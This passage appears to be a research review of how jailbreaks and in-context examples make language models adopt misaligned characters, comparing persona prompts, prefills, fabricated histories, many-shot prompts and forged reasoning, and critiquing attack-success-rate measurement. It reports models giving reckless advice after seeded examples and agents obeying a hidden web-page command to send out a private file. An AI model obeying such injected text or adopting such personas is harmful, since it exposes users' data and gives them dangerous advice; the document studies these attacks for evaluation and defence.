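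Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, studied the effect in recent models. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant giving reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 mostly unrelated questions. A judge model scored each answer for coherence and alignment, and counted coherent answers as misaligned if they scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Over ten different sets of examples, the misalignment rate was 30.6% for finance and 32.3% for sports. People who labelled a sample of the answers without knowing the conditions got similar rates.

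The model gave bad advice almost as often on more distant subjects. When Liu and colleagues removed every question that touched on money, health, physical risk or crime, the rates were still 28.6% and 31.4%. The effect also appeared on 35 new questions from another source, none of them about those subjects. One came from somebody who felt isolated after moving abroad, and the model told them to cut off all contact with friends and family back home. This is much like what a reckless adviser would say, and no example in the prompt had covered it.

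The same eight answers had very different effects depending on how they appeared. These are the rates for Gemini with one set of financial examples, in percent:

| How the bad answers appeared | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Example questions and answers, with the next answer left open | 37.5 |
| Excerpts from documents | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0 |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
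| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3 |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0 |

Harmful text affected the model only when the model took it as behaviour to continue, either because the format left an answer open or because the prompt asked it to continue. Asking it to continue had no effect when the documents contained sensible advice.

Liu and colleagues also tested fabricated histories by putting the bad answers in actual earlier assistant turns before asking the 35 new questions. Gemini gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time after the financial advice and 1.0% after the sports advice, and xAI's Grok 4.1 never did. When the examples were written out inside a single prompt, Gemini's rates on the same questions were 53% to 68%. So even with eight pieces of terrible advice in its apparent history, an assistant almost always gave good advice once the subject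 changed. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found that separate turns made their attack stronger, but there the last message continued the harmful subject. Together, the two results suggest that a false history is much more likely to keep a model giving harmful answers on the same topic than to give it a character that carries over to other topics.

Adding an instruction to keep the same style, attitude and way of deciding raised the rates to between 46% and 52% on Gemini and between 19% and 35% on Grok. When the bad answers came from a tool instead of the assistant, the instruction worked about as well on Gemini but almost never worked on Grok. A plain description of a misaligned persona, without examples, produced a rate of 68.8% on Gemini in the finance version of the test. As with Paul, telling the model whom to be had a much larger effect than showing it what that person had already said.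 Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain much of this, since a model can obey a request to behave recklessly without inferring anything about a character.

Adding more examples didn't strengthen the effect either. With two to eight financial examples, Gemini's rate was about 40%, but it fell to 27.4% with 16, 9.4% with 32 and 7.8% with 64, as the model refused more often. In contrast, many-shot jailbreaking of Claude 2.0 became more effective with more examples, as we would expect if every example added evidence for the same character. Gemini may have refused more because a long run of bad advice starts to look like an attack. But this test used only one set of examples, so their particular content might be responsible.

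The effect also did not appear in every model. Financial examples produced misaligned answers 10.9% of the time on Grok 4.1 and 1.6% on Kimi K2.5, but never on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. The zeros come from only 32 answers per test, and a model that gives misaligned answers 5% of the time would still give none in 32 about one time in five. Older open-weight models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with up to 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

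### Fading with distance

Fine-tuning experiments offer another way to tell a character from a pattern. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They measured how far each test question was from the training data in the original model's activations. Answers tended to be less evil the further the question was from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to play an evil persona showed no such trend.

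Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't give a model an evil persona. Misalignment fell by about half when the training data kept the same content but changed format, for instance from advice to computer code, which is odd if the model is learning what sort of person would write the data. Their judge model agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.60), though random errors of that kind would tend to hide a trend rather than create one.

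By this standard, Gemini's reckless adviser looks more like a persona than a copied pattern, because its bad advice was almost as common on distant subjects as on near ones. But Liu and colleagues measured distance differently, and the examples had no effect on at least a third of the unrelated questions.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning. It found a small set of directions in the activations that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common and that were present before any harmful training. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. These interventions are stronger evidence of causation than a correlation with distance. Both findings may hold if fine-tuning strengthens an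 existing persona mainly for questions that resemble the training data.

Fine-tuned models can also return to good behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) moved models into misalignment and back repeatedly, even with answer lengths evened out. Before that adjustment, a few good examples had seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, largely because the answers differed in length. Changing a model's weights should have a more lasting effect than putting a few bad answers in its context, so it would be surprising if the effect of those answers were harder to reverse.

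## What attack success rates show about control by a character

Few experiments follow a model past its first harmful answer, so most of the evidence about seeded characters consists of attack success rates. Each rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets per request, who judges the answers, what score counts as a success, which requests are tested, and how often the model would have complied anyway. Any of these can change the rate substantially even if the character's control over the model stays the same.

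### Many tries at one request

Suppose that a character takes hold on only 5% of tries, and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^K

If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 22.6% in five tries and 99.7% in 115, the number of prefills that Struppek and colleagues used on each request. An attack can therefore succeed on nearly every request even if the character fails to hold in 19 of 20 tries. The 99.7% shows what a patient attacker can get, but the 5% is closer to a measure of how strongly the context controls the model.

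The success rate for a single try is hard to infer from a published rate that counts several tries. On Kimi-K2-Thinking, the best prefill strategy worked on 91.6% of requests within five tries. If every request were equally hard, each try would need to work only about 39% of the time to produce that rate. But the rate would be the same if the strategy worked on every try for 91.6% of requests and never for the rest, and the prefill would then control the model much more reliably.

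Attack success rates often don't rise with more tries as they would if every request were equally hard. Without a prefill, Kimi's rate was 7.8% for five tries and 8.9% for 115 tries. If the requests had been equally hard, it would have risen to about 85%. The model evidently answered a few of the requests readily and refused the others almost every time.

Comparing attacks can also be meaningless when they get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier study that reported a success rate of 89% for an attack that varies the model's sampling settings and 31% for one that searches for odd strings of text. The study counted the best of 392 answers to each request for the first attack, but only a single answer for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by survival after two years and the old one by survival after three.

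They also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the randomness of its word choice turned up very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a method with no character, examples or prefill came close to the best jailbreak.

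Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at an ordinary level of randomness, asking the same model 50 AdvBench requests 100 times each. On a single try, it had complied with none of them. Over 100 tries, it complied at least once with 50% of them according to the judge model, and with about 42% according to a reading by hand. A jailbreak that gets 100 tries should have to beat this rate rather than the single-try rate of zero.

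The number of answers each attack is allowed can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, an attack that asks for a story with characters inside stories inside stories, with an attack that keeps rewording the request. On Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer each, while rewording succeeded on 64% with up to 25, which alone would suggest that fiction is the weaker device. When both had at most five answers, DeepInception reached 66% and rewording fell to 16%. The rewording attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

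### Empty successes

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) re-examined an earlier paper's claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When they repeated the attack, most of the answers were vague or incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues later saw the same kind of failure on Vicuna, where 31 of 50 answers to translated requests only translated the request back into English. A search for refusal phrases counts all of these answers as successes.

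StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built in response, gives each answer a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal makes the first factor zero. The other two terms, each rescaled from 0 to 1, measure how specific and how convincing the answer is. To check the scores, the team paid five people to rate 1,361 answers. On average, phrase search scored the answers 0.48 too high, a widely used GPT-4 judge 0.21 too high, and StrongREJECT 0.01 too high. Phrase search's ranking of 17 jailbreaks also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39, against 0.85 for StrongREJECT).

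In one of Souly and colleagues' examples, the model cackles like a villain, says it no longer cares and agrees to help, but then only splits the question into pieces. Two older judges scored this response as a complete jailbreak, while StrongREJECT scored it as zero. Zero is correct as a measure of harm, but the villain still seems to be the one speaking. Similarly, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' playful personas removed nearly all explicit refusals but added almost no harmful help. A strict judge can therefore give a low score even when the model has adopted a character, and a lenient judge can give a high score because the model sounds like the character, even when it gives no real help.

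A jailbreak can also make the model less able to help, so that its answer is not harmful even though the character holds. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to comply with everything, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions, so there was little refusal to overcome in either case. The jailbreaks that were best at getting past refusal elsewhere tended to make these answers worse. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the Assistant has returned.

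Judges can also rank attacks in opposite orders, which a difference in strictness alone wouldn't explain. A classifier that Nguyen and colleagues tested gave DeepInception a success rate of 0%, while their judge model gave it 37.3%. For translated requests, the classifier's rate was 62.7% and the judge model's was 2.7%. Perhaps the classifier was poor at recognising harm inside a story, but nobody can tell which judge was wrong without human labels for each answer.

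Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors distort a comparison. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers flagged) × α + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − α)

Two equally safe models can have different measured attack success rates even if the judge is equally accurate on both. For example, suppose both models give harmful answers half the time. If the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, and 76% and 16% of the second model's, it is right about 80% of each model's answers, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The same thing can happen between two attacks on one model. A persona prompt changes the style of every answer, including harmless ones, so a judge validated on plain answers may make different errors on theatrical ones.

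### Requests and thresholds

Some test sets contain requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests in that large comparison and found questions about how to use adult dating apps and how adult websites charge their customers. They judged that answering ten requests about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's rules in only one case. Even without an attack, models had complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 requests. AdvBench repeats some requests. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520, so an attack that happens to work on that topic is counted as a success 24 times.

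The cut-off for success also affects how attacks compare. In *ContextualJailbreak*, the advantage of separate turns over a single message more than doubled when only the top score counted as a success.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and both estimates are accurate. Better judges and matched numbers of tries can improve accuracy. But researchers designed these rates to estimate how often an attacker gets what he asked for, so even an accurate rate is only indirect evidence of how much a character controls the model.

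### Four ways to explain a success

When an attack works, the model may have adopted a character. If it has, stronger evidence for the character should make success more likely, and the character's manner should appear on subjects the attacker never mentioned. That manner should persist through a few neutral turns, at least while the text that established it is still in the context. Reminding the model who the Assistant is should bring back the Assistant's tone along with its refusals. The model's activations should move away from the Assistant and towards the new character's traits.

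The model may instead have copied a pattern from the examples in its context. If so, attacks should succeed more often as the number of examples grows, but mainly on requests that resemble the examples in subject and format. The model should continue the pattern while similar text dominates the context and stop after a few recent examples of something else. Its activations should change as they do when it learns any harmless task from examples, with no particular movement away from the Assistant.

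A third possibility is that the attack carried the model past the point where it normally refuses. If so, a few words should be enough, and adding more should help little. The effect should last only for the current answer, and the model should refuse again when it starts a new one. The refusal signal should be weak even though the model still represents the request as harmful, and the model's position relative to the Assistant may hardly change.

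Finally, the model may have mistaken who was speaking. The attack's success should then depend on how closely the text imitates that speaker, not on its length or the quality of its argument. The model can be expected to act on whatever the text seems to authorise, on any subject, and otherwise behave normally. Rewording the text should end the effect, and a role probe should show the wrong speaker before the model has written anything.

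These explanations can be true at the same time. For instance, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* found that a persona can switch off refusal, so a character may be why a model didn't refuse.

The prediction about dose is the least useful for telling a character from a pattern, as Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, show. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of someone saying whether various statements were things they would say. The answers fitted a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. "Yes" was the persona's answer only half the time, so repeating one word wouldn't work. The team also steered the model towards or away from the persona, and fitted this formula to the results:

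log odds of the persona's answer = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b reflects how unlikely the persona is at the start, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The team fitted b and the constants γ, α and a to the model's behaviour. The exponent makes later examples count for less, which removes the mismatch between G.'s formula and the many-shot results. Plotted against N^(1−α), the probability of the persona's answer follows an S-shaped curve, and steering shifts the curve left or right. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with data left out of the fitting.

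The close fit supports the idea that models weigh evidence in roughly the way G. suggested. But Bigelow and colleagues got similar results on a task with no persona, in which Llama had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. So a smooth dose curve can't show that the belief is about a character, even when a theory of belief predicts the curve almost perfectly.

### The attacks compared

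The table compares the main attacks with these predictions. The row on reckless advice refers to a single prompt that contains written examples and leaves the next answer blank.

| Attack | More text or examples | Other subjects | Later turns | What weakens it | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | One description can be enough | Bad advice on unrelated questions | Fades after practical requests | Reminders, activation capping | Far from the Assistant |
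| Examples of reckless advice | Weaker beyond eight examples | Bad advice on about 30% of mostly unrelated questions | Not tested | Labelling them as bad examples | Not measured |
| Many-shot prompt | Steady rise in Claude 2.0, erratic in later models | No spread from discrimination to deception | Not tested | A warning, or one refusal at the end | Request looks less harmful |
| Prefilled answer | A few words can be enough | Not tested | Refusal returns in a new turn | Opening a new turn | Refusal signal drops, some harm signal remains |
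| Fabricated history | One exchange can be enough | Bad advice on under 5% of unrelated questions | Hardly tested | Leaving real refusals in the record | Request looks slightly less harmful |
| Forged reasoning | Depends on style | Not tested | Not tested | Plainer wording | Looks like the model's own reasoning |

Persona prompts support the character explanation best. They are the only attack with relevant evidence in every column, and most of that evidence favors the explanation. The activations move away from the Assistant, pushing them back removes many of the harmful answers, and the demon persona produces more harmful answers than the angel persona. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' tests, a plain description of a misaligned persona made Gemini give bad advice on most of a set of unrelated questions, though Gemini may partly have been following the prompt.

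The character's control is also quite weak. Adding a persona without a cover story raised the success rate of a bare request by less than four points, and Qwen's information broker persona faded during ordinary questions even though its instructions were still in the context. Since a character needs both an instruction and suitable questions to persist, "role" seems a better word than "takeover".

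The best evidence that a model can infer a character nobody described comes from giving it examples of reckless advice. Examples about finance led to reckless advice about loneliness, which is hard to explain as copying. But the effect was large in only one model, and it shrank with more examples.

Evidence from many-shot prompts is mixed on whether a character controls the model's responses. Claude 2.0 insulted people who asked about guitars, which suggests a character, but its compliance didn't carry over from discrimination to deception, which fits better with the model copying a pattern. Neither explanation accounts for why harmless filler works on newer models.

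Fabricated histories seem to work mostly by committing the model to a task already under way. In most of Meng and colleagues' tests, invented vows of obedience added almost nothing to the success rate, while an invented poor answer that the user wanted improved added a good deal. The results for prefills support the character explanation even less. Prefills that started the instructions worked much better than those that agreed to give them, and the model refused again as soon as it had a new turn.

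Forged reasoning is the clearest case of a model mistaking who is speaking. Ye and colleagues also tested it on agents summarising a web page that contained a hidden command to send out a private file. The command alone worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%, although the attack included no instruction to take on another identity. In a separate test, stating that a command came from the user made the model's activations for that command more like those for user text.

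The attacks with the highest success rates provide little evidence that a character controls the model's answers. With 115 prefills, Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a harmful answer to every request, and *ContextualJailbreak* used false conversation histories to reach 100% on three models. Persona prompts reached 42.5% on GPT-4 in the 2023 study of persona modulation. Differences in models, judges and numbers of tries could account for much of that gap, but it is still a reason not to treat a high success rate as evidence of a strong character.

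The column for later turns has the fewest entries because most studies don't continue the conversation after an attack succeeds. Those turns are the most important evidence of whether a character controls what follows.

### Measuring how far a character has taken over

Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tries instead of reporting a single success rate. A curve that starts low and climbs slowly indicates an occasional lapse, while one that starts high indicates reliable control of the first answer. Plotting the curve would take little extra work, because most researchers already collect the answers. The curve would still describe only harmful answers to harmful requests.

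A better test of control by a character is whether the jailbreak also changes unrelated traits, measured with questions the model has no reason to refuse. After a jailbreak that casts the model as a tax evader, a researcher could ask whether to return a lost wallet or how to comfort a friend, then compare the answers with those the same model gives without the attack. Two controls would help to interpret any difference: a prompt with the same cover story but an honest character, and a set of examples with the same format but harmless content. If only the dishonest character changes the answer about the wallet, a lack of refusal can't explain the change.

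To test whether a character survives neutral turns, the researcher would delete the attack, keep the model's answers, add some ordinary exchanges and then test the model again. Fraile Navarro's work on Paul, the personal agent, shows that such a test can easily go wrong. Increasing the number of automated check-ins from one to 15 didn't make failures more common, so a character needn't fade gradually. After a failure, a correction from the user restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions.

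Ordinary conversation was also weak evidence that an agent was still speaking as Paul. When the user's greeting left out Paul's name, all ten agents without his description replied without visible confusion. When asked directly who they were, all ten said Claude. Fraile Navarro distinguishes a represented identity, which the model has information about, from an enacted one, which it speaks as. A jailbroken model might similarly be able to describe its villain well after it has stopped playing him. Asking directly is less reliable with a villain than with Paul, because a deceitful character might claim to be the Assistant. Testers therefore also need to ask questions that the villain and the Assistant would answer differently.

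*The text needed to undo it.* Bigelow and colleagues' formula gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes as likely as the alternative:

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of b = −8, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, N* is 64. If steering towards the Assistant lowers the log odds by another 8, N* rises to 256. Across the tested settings, predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. A researcher could also work in reverse, starting with a character in place, adding examples of the Assistant until the model was equally likely to answer as either one, and reporting how many it took.

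Nobody has tested the formula on such mixtures, and it ignores order. This is a serious problem because one refusal at the end of a many-shot prompt had a much larger effect than the same refusal at the start. Any measure of how much text it takes to dislodge the character would have to include where the text was placed. It would also need a comparison with neutral text of the same length. If neutral text, such as a recipe, dislodged the character as quickly as text showing good conduct, the character was probably fading by itself.

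A researcher can measure a model's activations before it replies, and these can show a change in its internal position that isn't visible in its answer. Distance from the Assistant isn't enough on its own to identify the character. In *The Assistant Axis*, it took between 4 and 19 directions to account for 70% of the variation among characters, and the main direction couldn't separate the angel from the demon. Directions for particular traits would help, such as the "evil" direction in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. A role probe would show whether the model had instead mistaken who was speaking.

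The scale also has to be set separately for each language. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's default Assistant and its characters were further apart in Chinese than in any of the other 30 languages, and that the direction between them was unusually different from the English one (a similarity of 0.62). In languages with little text on the web, the separation was smaller, and only 38% of role-play answers were fully in character, compared with 82% in widely used languages. A movement along the axis that is small relative to the separation in Chinese could therefore cover most of the distance to a new character in Swahili.

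Measurements of position are more convincing when researchers also change the position. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a set of persona directions in the activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. Blocking the same directions in the weight updates left the misalignment rate at 26.6%, almost the original rate, so the result can depend on where researchers intervene.

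A comparable test of jailbreaks would block the character's directions while the attack is in the context, then check both the harmful answer and the unrelated traits. If both returned to normal, the attack probably depended on the character, but if the model still gave the harmful answer after the traits returned to normal, it probably didn't. The closest test so far is activation capping, which stopped nearly 60% of the harmful answers to persona prompts. The rest may have remained because a single axis doesn't capture every character, because the cap was too weak, or because some attacks worked without a character.
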